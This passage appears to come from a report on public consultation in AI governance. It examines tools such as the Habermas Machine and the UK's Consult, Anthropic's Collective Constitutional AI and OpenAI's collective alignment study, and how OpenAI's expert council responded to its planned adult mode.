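A model can also go out of date. Delgado and colleagues point out that people's values change, sometimes because of the consultation itself. Someone may at first think only about getting resources nearby, then hear from others and begin to consider what would be best for everyone. A model trained on the earlier answers would still vote for the earlier view. The researchers could retrain it, but Delgado and colleagues found that this becomes difficult as the number of people grows.

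*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) raises a more basic objection to collecting and combining preferences. It accepts that this can build trust when stakeholders have fairly equal power, citing the research behind WeBuildAI, but argues that it works badly for assigning children to schools, where the stakes are high and some families have far more power than others. A ranking gives a family no way to reject every school. Likewise, a volunteer's model can choose between two pantries, but the volunteer cannot use it to propose that the charity buy another van.

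*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* suggests a similar kind of voting for AI systems assembled from many people's models, with each contributor's model ranking the options. This remains a suggestion, as the researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally and say they did not implement collective governance.

### The Habermas Machine

Organisations sometimes want a position that a group could accept but that nobody has written yet. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, is meant to write one. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on public discussion.

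Participants never talk to one another directly. Each first writes an opinion. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. The system uses a voting rule to choose between the drafts. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), participants then rank the statements and criticise the top one, and the system uses the criticisms to write a new version.

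The researchers tested the system in a large British study, and more than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). This advantage is fairly small, so a company consulting one group of eight people might reasonably still hire a mediator. The system is more useful to a company consulting thousands of groups, which could not find enough mediators. The researchers thought the main opportunity was deliberation that is "time-efficient, fair, and scalable".

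*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) summarises the other findings. Groups were less divided after the process. Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first versions, even after the analysis allowed for the extra time and effort they had put in. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the ones revised in response to criticism tended to give minorities too much weight. This may be because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it.

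Critics question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's (2025) objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people reasoning freely together, and that Habermas himself did not argue for steering deliberation towards consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) argued that designers' choices of what to optimise, which training data to use and how to count votes already imply a view of what deliberation is for.

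Groups can also endorse the same statement but understand it differently. In the role-play example, parents and users might all endorse a statement that the company should release the feature "with strong protection for minors", but the parents may be thinking of passport checks and the users of a date-of-birth box. Before counting the endorsements, a company could avoid this problem by asking each group which of the company's options the statement would allow.

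Software like this speeds up the mediator's work but saves participants little effort. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how much deliberation can happen. The paper explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

Such representatives would need to know what their people think, and models are bad at guessing this from a description. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested six models playing 640 fictional people and made 110 comparisons between demographic groups. The best model got the direction of the difference right in only 51 of them, and the worst in 29. The models also made people's answers too similar. In a separate test with 256 American personas, 97% to 100% of those played by one recent model gave the same answer on each of three questions out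 of five. A representative that had first interviewed the person it represents at length might do much better, but a company should check this before letting it speak for anyone.

### Consult

Consult, the British government tool that people discussed in Nesta's workshops, sorts responses by theme and does not try to find agreement. It works in four steps:

1. Software looks for common themes in all the answers to a question. Analysts who work by hand usually draw up their themes from a sample.
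2. Officials who know the policy edit the list, for example by merging two themes or splitting one.
3. A language model assigns each response to one or more themes.
4. Officials can correct the assignments, and a dashboard counts how often each theme appears.

The first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures that do not involve surgery. Six expert reviewers checked Consult's assignments and left 60% of responses unchanged. The average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.76 out of 1. It combines precision, the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer kept, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found:

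F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer decides on A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

Makinson and colleagues, who work for the team that built Consult, argue that policymakers care more about the order of the themes than the exact counts, and that the reviewers' corrections had a negligible effect on the order. The corrections moved themes by only about one place on average, but on the question the paper uses as an illustration, they changed which theme ranked first. Consult put theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After the corrections, B was first with 329 and A second with 250.

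A larger test followed in a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers 87,738 responses and 125 reviewers.

| Consultation | What the test compared | Identical themes | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | Consult with one reviewer | 60% | 0.76 |
| Disability benefits | Consult with one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
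| Disability benefits | Two reviewers with each other | 65% | 0.710 |

The evaluation concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process, because reviewers agreed with it more than with each other. However, the reviewers saw Consult's themes already ticked and changed those they thought were wrong. Any response a reviewer left unchanged counted as full agreement with Consult, but two reviewers agreed fully on a response only if they both left it unchanged or made the same changes. If each independently left 73% of responses unchanged, both would leave the same response unchanged only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). They would therefore seem to agree less with each other than with Consult, unless they often made identical corrections.

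The reviewers changed more than a quarter of Consult's assignments, so they were not approving everything. But they spent 19 seconds or less on half of the responses, and a reviewer can easily leave a plausible assignment unchanged. A fairer test would have people choose themes before seeing the ones Consult assigned.

An appendix to the same evaluation, covering responses submitted through a campaign website, gives another reason for caution. In the first phase, Consult's F1 scores against two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the reviewers' score of 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, Consult scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. Incubator for AI calls the results encouraging but does not explain the jump. A change this large suggests that the score depends heavily on the list of themes or on how people review, as well as on how well the model interprets responses.

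Think Digital Partners (2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If that was the total staff time, they averaged less than two seconds per response, so they presumably checked only some of them. Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, compared with 55% agreement between two human teams.

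Consult is weakest when somebody makes a point that is not on the list. In the Scottish test, it used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No reason given", because Consult had recorded people who gave an unexpected reason as giving none.

The model did not cause all of this. Reviewers sometimes chose "Other" by mistake, or for responses that were just negative. When they returned to these responses, they often found that Consult's first, longer list of themes had covered the point. Officials had spent many hours editing that list and later thought they should have changed it less. In the benefits consultation, reviewers marked only 4.5% of responses as "None of the above", though that was still about 3,200.

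That consultation also gave some evidence that Consult is fair. Reviewers changed the themes Consult had assigned to 27.0% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% of responses from people who did not. The two groups' points were also equally likely to be missing from the list.

The Scottish officials liked Consult, and one said it had saved "a heck of a lot of time". They wanted to stop checking every response but did not yet trust the tool enough to do so. Members of the public in Nesta's workshops were also fairly positive, although most worried about manipulation. TechRadar's *Humphrey to the rescue* reports experts' warnings that AI analysis can miss important human insight.

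The government has good financial reasons to continue. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, its page about Consult, estimates that it spends £20 million a year analysing consultation responses. The Department for Transport has developed a separate tool with the Alan Turing Institute, after researching what the public thought of using AI in this way. Computer Weekly reports that the team examined demographic bias, among other things.

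### What machine summaries leave out

Consult keeps every response under a heading, so an official can still open the original. If a company instead asks a language model to condense a thousand comments into a page, omissions are much harder to notice.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarise people's opinions. For one part, researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. They asked each person whether their opinion differed from most people's. A separate model, trained on the judgements of thousands of people, scored from 0 to 1 how well a summary represented each opinion.

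People who thought they were in a minority scored lower with every model. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall score.

The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. These scored about 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was at most 0.002, so group size does not explain the difference. The exact figures are less certain, because the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48).

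Of the people who either felt their views were unusual or wrote something unusual, fewer than one in ten did both. Some who felt unusual had made common comments, such as that they weren't sure about tariffs and wanted more data. Others didn't realise they were unusual, including someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. A company therefore cannot rely on asking people whether they feel overlooked to find the comments that a summary is likely to miss.

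A one-page summary of a thousand opinions has to leave out most details, some of which may matter. In the role-play example, the teenager's tip about getting past the age check would be an outlier, so a summary could omit it. Summaries are a reasonable way to learn what people commonly think, but to find rare risks, the company needs a separate search, and somebody has to read the results. Giving the model more comments may not help, because the quality of the summaries stopped improving at around 100 opinions.

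Models could also treat people differently for reasons unrelated to their opinions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that models may neglect the middle of a long text, favour some parties or represent speakers of less common languages less faithfully. The evidence on whether position in the text matters is mixed, since *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that the order of the opinions made no meaningful difference.

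A model that includes every comment may still misjudge what a comment is about. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. In a sample of 150 comments, the models were right more than 90% of the time about whether the writer supported the rule. But when asked to name the main argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4% of the comments, and they gave three or four different answers on 78%.

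Some of these differences are just wording, but others could affect the decision. A convenience-store worker objected to a rule that required keeping a set number of items on display, because fresh food would spoil. One model labelled this "small store burden" and another "inventory waste". The first label might lead an official to exempt small shops, and the second to relax the rule for perishable food in all shops.

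Giving the models a list of 17 categories written by experts raised full agreement to 30%, but individual models chose the same category as a human only 41% to 70% of the time. Najera and colleagues argue that the list mostly hides the disagreement, because a comment with two arguments still gets one label. Consult avoids part of this problem by allowing several themes per response.

They recommend running several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. In one trial, a person labelled 40 comments, saw the models' labels and then revised 21 of their own labels. Nine of the revised labels expressed an idea that neither the person nor any model had come up with in the first round. A trial with one reader and 40 comments is not much evidence, but the method is inexpensive and lets people spend their time on the comments that are hardest to classify.

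Using models to predict comments is riskier than using them to sort comments. *DOCKET* (2026), which draws on 42.3 million public comments on proposed US federal rules, asked models how a rule should change and compared their answers with what people had written. The models' comments sounded realistic, but they mostly matched the points made by government bodies and businesses, and rarely those made by unions, campaigners or individuals. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not fix this. If the electricity supplier asked a model what its call-centre staff would say about the chatbot, the answer might be closer to what their managers would say.

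## Two cases in which public input changed rules for AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described a public consultation in enough detail for outsiders to follow most of it, from the question to the finished rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked Americans to write and vote on principles for a chatbot. In 2025 OpenAI asked people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers, and used the results to revise its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave.

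### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. The company first writes a constitution, which in 2023 was a list of short principles. During training, the model writes two answers to a prompt, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones picked. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a readable list more easily than the thousands of separate choices that paid raters make in other training methods.

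A company can also replace the list and leave the rest of the training alone. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, did this with a list drawn from public votes:

1. Recruit. A survey company found 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. Its tools did not cover race, so the researchers could not balance the sample on that. They also screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data.
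2. Vote. Participants used a version of Polis, the website on which people vote on one another's statements. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. Moderate. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. That left 275 statements.
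4. Select. They ranked the statements by Polis's score for support across opinion groups and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas.
5. Rewrite. They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. Train. They trained one model on the public list and another on Anthropic's own, which they called the standard constitution. Everything else about the training was the same.

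### The researchers' choices

Participants wrote and voted on the statements, but the researchers made many decisions between the votes and the finished list. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and published their data and code so that others could make different choices.

Huang and colleagues began by writing 21 example statements to show participants what was suitable. In pilots without examples, people were confused and proposed things that training could not change. Seven of the 21 came directly from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They think the examples made little difference, because only the first few voters were likely to see mostly examples. But Polis's developers acknowledge that early statements tend to collect more votes, and examples can also influence what people think they may ask for.

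The researchers removed more than three-quarters of the contributed statements during moderation. Many were duplicates, but others contained real opinions. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because their chatbot had no way to report anything. An AI agent with access to email could do so, so a company that repeated the vote today would have less reason to leave that statement out.

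The researchers limited the list to 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. A list of similar length was less likely to disrupt training and made the two models easier to compare. These technical reasons are sensible but unrelated to how many principles the public wanted. The researchers could instead have kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight.

In practice the cut-off was a Polis score of 0.723. Polis had sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the score multiplies the share of support in one group by the share in the other. A statement with equal support in both groups therefore needed about 85% in each (0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72). A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller would have scored only 0.67 and missed the list, even with support from about 86% of all participants.

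*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. This description is partly accurate, because people who rejected a principle would still have to use a model trained on it. But a statement needed far more than a bare majority to make the list, and the smaller group could keep out ideas that the larger one liked.

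The scores are also less precise than three decimal places suggest. Participants cast about 38 votes each, at most 14% of the possible votes on the 275 statements. Blair and colleagues found that rankings like this become unreliable when so many votes are missing. The median statement scored 0.70, just under the cut-off, so a few more votes could easily have moved some statements across it.

This probably did not change the character of the list much, because participants agreed with each other on most statements. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart (for example, 85% agreeing and 10% disagreeing). A mistake near the cut-off would usually have replaced one popular statement with another.

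Merging the statements changed how much each idea counted in training, because the more often an idea appears in the list, the more often it guides the choice between two answers. Anthropic's constitution, for example, uses the word "harmless" six times. The researchers merged repeated ideas in the public list because some people had probably repeated a point without seeing it was already on the site. As a result, an idea that one person suggested could count as much as one that 50 people had thought of independently.

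The rewording could also have changed the meaning of participants' statements. A participant who agrees that AI should be respectful may not want the most respectful answer possible, which could be long-winded or leave out an unwelcome fact. The researchers changed as few words as they could, but they did not ask participants whether the new versions still expressed their views.

### How the two models compared

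About half of the concepts in the public list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public list put more emphasis on being objective and impartial, and on being easy to understand and adaptable for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles described behaviour to aim for, whereas Anthropic's focused more on behaviour to avoid.

| Test | Model trained on the public list | Model trained on Anthropic's list |
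|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

The two ratings come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the answer they preferred. They are Elo scores, as used in chess, and a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. The difference in helpfulness was within the margin of error. The difference in harmlessness was larger but still small, and only just outside the margin. It is also unclear which model was less harmful, because the paper's text describes the figures as harmlessness scores, on which the model with Anthropic's list did better, while its table labels them "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

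The bias test uses questions that do not contain enough information for an answer and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype to answer them. The fall in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public list's emphasis on accessibility.

Since only the lists differed, they are the most likely explanation. The public list had different content, a more positive tone and fewer repetitions, and any of these could have helped. Training another model on Anthropic's list with the repetitions removed would have helped separate these effects. The researchers also trained only one model on each list, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

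Huang and colleagues also compared the models' political opinions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. Somewhat unexpectedly, the model with the public list resembled every group slightly less, by 2 to 3 percentage points. They think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. A sample of Americans had asked for an impartial chatbot, which would not answer opinion surveys the way Americans do. A company that judged its model by how closely its opinions matched the public's would have counted the lower match as a failure.

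On some controversial questions, though, the model with the public list was more willing to answer than the model with Anthropic's list. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific evidence, while the other model declined to answer. Huang and colleagues think the public list's emphasis on objectivity explains both results, because it favours stating the scientific consensus where there is evidence and staying out of matters of opinion such as politics. Two members of the research team wrote the prompts for these conversations to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often ordinary users would notice any.

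None of the tests directly measured whether the models followed their principles. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and testing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. The public vote also did not settle what to do when principles conflict. Participants judged each statement separately, which left the choice to the model when, say, the friendliest answer was not the most objective.

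The experimental model did not replace Claude, but one idea from the public list reached the product. Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3 says the company drew on this public process to add a principle about being understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities. The change is small for a process with 1,002 participants and 38,252 votes, but outsiders can trace it from a participant's statement to a rule in a released model, which is not possible for most consultations.

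Anthropic does not seem to have repeated the vote with a new sample. Its 2026 dialogues with religious and cross-cultural groups were private discussions with invited guests. The constitution has also changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes it as emphasising character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's rules of action. Voting on short statements suited a list of short principles, but it is less clear how a thousand people would vote on a description of someone's character.

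### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI already had a long set of rules, and it asked people about answers that a chatbot might give rather than about the rules themselves. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

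OpenAI wrote the prompts with a model's help, choosing subjects on which reasonable people might disagree. One asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each prompt, participants saw four answers. Three represented different opinions on how best to respond, and the fourth came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking, and rated a set of criteria for a good answer. They could also write their own criteria. Each person did this for 5 to 20 prompts.

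OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same four answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

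### Why 80% agreement is not endorsement

The participants ranked answers and never reviewed the Model Spec as a document, so the 80% figure does not show that 80% of people approve of the Spec. Somebody can prefer the answer that a rule recommends without accepting the rule, or without accepting that OpenAI should write it.

The figure also depends on which answers people saw. Four answers make six pairs, and OpenAI's list of limits refers to pairwise preferences, so 80% probably means that a person and the ranker put about five of the six pairs in the same order. If one answer is so bad that both put it last, they already agree on three pairs. If the ranker then ordered the other three answers at random, it would get half of the remaining pairs right on average, for a total of 75%. A figure of 80% could mean close agreement on difficult questions or little more than agreement about which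 answers are terrible.

OpenAI's follow-up shows that predicting which answers people prefer is harder when the answers are alike. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) made these predictions using criteria that participants had rated and written, but this time all the answers were versions of one that participants had already liked. The criteria predicted the preferred answer in a little over 60% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Such percentages mean little without knowing what people were comparing. Because the two studies measured different things, the gap between 80% and 60% does not show that the Spec represents people better than their own criteria do.

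The ranker is also a problem. OpenAI says that the model behind it had learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. It might have agreed with participants because of that training rather than because of the Spec. OpenAI could check by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the Spec would explain little of it. The Spec is also vague in places, so a different model could interpret the same sentence differently and produce a different percentage.

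An average can also hide the most important disagreements. If people agree with the ranker on nearly every question about honesty but on few about political persuasion, the average will still look reassuring. The participants were not representative of the world's public. English readers in Mexico or Chile are probably better educated than most people there, and people who don't read English could not take part.

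The study is still useful to OpenAI. If the Spec, as a model reads it, had favoured answers that most participants disliked, the figure should have been much lower. The study was also precise enough to identify the disagreements, which OpenAI needed for the next step.

### From disagreements to proposed rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Spec. In one, a researcher read participants' rankings and written explanations and proposed new wording. A model then checked whether the explanations supported the idea behind each change, contradicted it or were unrelated to it.

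The other method was fully automated. A model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed a change to the wording, and the Model Spec Ranker ranked the answers again using the new wording. The proposal was kept if the new rankings matched participants' more often. OpenAI tried giving the model large batches of conversations, which helps it find broad patterns, and one conversation at a time, which helps it find subtle points. The proposals overlapped substantially.

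The researcher noticed things that the automated version missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But OpenAI hopes to consult many more people, and one person cannot read the explanations of a million participants.

The automated method has a more basic weakness. It rewards whatever wording makes the ranker's output match people's judgments, so it may change a good sentence because the ranker misinterprets it. OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on which model does the ranking. It also worries that people would struggle to understand how a process with many automated parts reached a rule, and so might not see the process as legitimate.

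Someone had to guess at a general rule from people's reactions to particular answers. A person who dislikes a chatbot's dismissive reply about astrology might want one that is more open-minded, more polite or just shorter. OpenAI says the only way to know would be to go back and ask people about the proposed rule and its effects, which it did not do before settling on the final proposals.

### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

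OpenAI staff then checked the proposals against the company's safety policy, changes already under way and practical limits, such as whether a model could reliably work out what a user intended. OpenAI distinguished clarifications, which express an existing principle better, from changes to the principles themselves. It also said that changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot override.

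OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a technology vendor, reproduces the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted and OpenAI's reasons for holding back two others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the same three changes.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is acceptable, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
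| Allow political content more closely tailored to its audience | Not adopted | Someone could use it for individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already intended to allow it, but safeguards needed more research and product work |

The adopted change is modest. The old sentence allowed "general persuasive political content", which left it unclear whether a speech attacking one senator counted as general. The new sentence allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the politician, party or campaign. Both versions prohibit exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

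OpenAI has a good reason for refusing tailored political content. There is little wrong with rewriting a single leaflet for farmers, but there is a danger in somebody producing a million leaflets, each adapted to what its reader fears most. Participants couldn't see that danger in the answers they ranked because they looked at one conversation at a time.

But this also means participants answered a different question from the one OpenAI had to decide. Many of them favoured more tailored content, and it is impossible to tell how many would have changed their minds if OpenAI had described the risk. In Meta's 2023 forum, adding one condition changed the answers substantially. OpenAI could likewise have added the risk to the question and asked again.

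The same problem affects the result on erotica. A large share of participants supported allowing it, but OpenAI notes that they did so without considering children's safety or whether users might become emotionally dependent. A participant could want adults to have the feature, but only once there is a reliable age check, and would then agree with OpenAI's delay. Ranking four answers gave participants no good way to express this.

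On these three proposals, OpenAI did what the public wanted when it thought its existing rule already supported the request, and refused when granting the request meant accepting a new risk. LLMBase concludes that the company keeps final authority, and OpenAI never suggested otherwise. But publishing its reasons makes its decisions easier to criticise, because anyone who thinks tailored political content is safe now knows which argument to answer.

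### What happened to the changes

OpenAI had also sought public input before the August study. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published that February, announced a version of the Spec that drew partly on pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

OpenAI kept the August data, and in January 2026 Hitzig and colleagues released a cleaned-up set of about 15,000 criteria from 986 prompts. They kept the full set as a record of what people disagreed about. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should leave out religious commentary, and another was that it should include the Islamic context. They also made a shorter set, with up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that this version often reflects the dominant views in the group, which is a predictable result of removing conflicting criteria.

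To test the criteria, OpenAI brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new people from 31 countries. The criteria worked about equally well for both groups, so they did not just reflect the original participants' quirks. They put about 75% of pairs in the right order when predicting the group's combined ranking, but were less accurate at predicting one person's choices. This would be expected if individual tastes partly cancel out, and it is a reason to be careful when a company says that its model matches "what people want".

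OpenAI brought back 685 of the original participants to rank more answers, but missed the opportunity to ask them whether the new sentence on political content matched what they had meant.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said the company was investing in collective alignment and similar ways to gather public feedback. OpenAI has therefore extended the study, but it does not seem to have turned another group's rankings into published changes to the Spec.

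OpenAI has since reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also adjusted some default behaviour and removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

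It is unclear whether the sentence on political content is still in the new Spec. Mowshowitz compared the new Spec with the previous version and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the firmest prohibitions unchanged, which makes a deliberate reversal less likely. But Mowshowitz also found that OpenAI had moved or reworded many passages, often piecemeal. Such edits could unintentionally remove a clarification that depends on a few words.

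The 80% figure is also out of date. OpenAI built its prompts around the February 2025 Spec, including its sections on being empathetic and on refusing requests briefly and neutrally. OpenAI would have to run the comparison again to find out how well people agree with the version its models follow now.

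## What happens when advisers object to a product

In August 2025 OpenAI put off allowing erotica for adults because the safeguards needed more work, although many participants in its ranking study had supported the change. Two months later the company announced that it would go ahead, and on the same day it introduced a council of outside experts, who later opposed the plan.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

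OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members, from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and child development. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), they would advise the company, ask questions and help define what healthy interactions with AI look like. OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

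Some members had earlier advised OpenAI informally on ChatGPT's parental controls, which the company already wanted to build. They helped it choose which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and OpenAI says their comments shaped the tone of those messages.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults". He had not warned staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the policy to film ratings, which protect children but leave adults free to choose (Fortune, 2025).

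In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the feature, by then known as adult mode. The members unanimously objected, arguing that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council it planned to go ahead anyway. The Decoder's summary calls the objection a vote, but Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes only a unanimous warning, so there may have been no formal ballot.

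OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December, then in early 2026. In early March it delayed the feature again to work on higher priorities, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). The Wall Street Journal revealed the council's objection in mid-March. At that point OpenAI still hoped to launch in about a month, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*. The first version would have produced only text.

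The Journal also reported that OpenAI's age check, which estimates whether someone is over 18 from how they use ChatGPT, at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so an error rate that high could mean about 12 million of them are misclassified. OpenAI replied that its software performed as well as others in the industry and that no such system could be foolproof.

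In the role-play example, a check that stopped 88 out of 100 minors would easily have met the minimum standard of 75. But with a product this large, a check that meets the minimum can still let in millions of children. Before setting a minimum, a company should work out how many children it would let through.

On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The company said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before making any decision about the product. According to the newspaper's account, repeated in AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity, and investors thought it risked the company's reputation for too little gain.

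OpenAI also faced technical problems, because it had trained its models to avoid sexual content and found this hard to reverse. When engineers used training data that included such content, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica.

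### Whether the council made a difference

The council's opposition to adult mode may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve it. In January the members warned about emotional dependence, and in March OpenAI said it needed research on emotional attachments.

But the objection was clearly not enough by itself, since OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after hearing it in January. Employees had also raised the risks of compulsive use and of chatbots displacing real relationships, so the idea for the research could have come from them.

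Alternatively, the council may have made no difference. OpenAI had unhappy investors, an unreliable age check and a model that was hard to train. It was already dropping side projects, and in the same week it announced the end of Sora, its video app. Business Today (2026) links these decisions to a renewed focus on core products before a possible stock-market listing. Neither AFP nor Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) mentions the council when explaining why OpenAI gave up on the feature. This omission is weak evidence, though, because reporters can only pass on the reasons their sources give them.

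The council's objection most plausibly added to other pressures on OpenAI, mainly after it became public. OpenAI shelved the product less than two weeks after the Journal's report. By then, any investor worried about OpenAI's reputation could read that its own experts had unanimously warned against the product. The Next Web counted at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and a lawyer in any future case about adult mode could have cited the warning. This is an inference from the timing, since the news accounts do not describe an investor citing the council. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

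Better evidence would come from OpenAI's internal records and from what it does next.

| Possible role of the council | What internal records would show | What OpenAI would do next |
|---|---|---|
| It changed the outcome | Executives cite the council when they tighten the launch conditions or stop work | Wait for the research on dependence, even if the age check becomes reliable |
| It added weight to other pressures | Staff or investors use the council's warning to support their own objections | Reconsider when several of the objections have weakened |
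| It made no difference | Executives decide on cost, age checks and strategy without discussing the warning | Launch once the age check and the business case improve, with or without the research |

The most useful documents would probably be the lists of conditions for launching adult mode from before and after the January meeting. If OpenAI lowered the error rate it would accept, or added a test for dependence, soon after the briefing, the council would deserve much more credit. An unchanged list would suggest that the company heard the advice but did not act on it.

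### Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras. Its AI Ethics Board had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, and influenced the company's decisions for several years. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and persuading the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. These claims come from board members, but they were explaining why they had lost faith in Axon and had little reason to flatter it.

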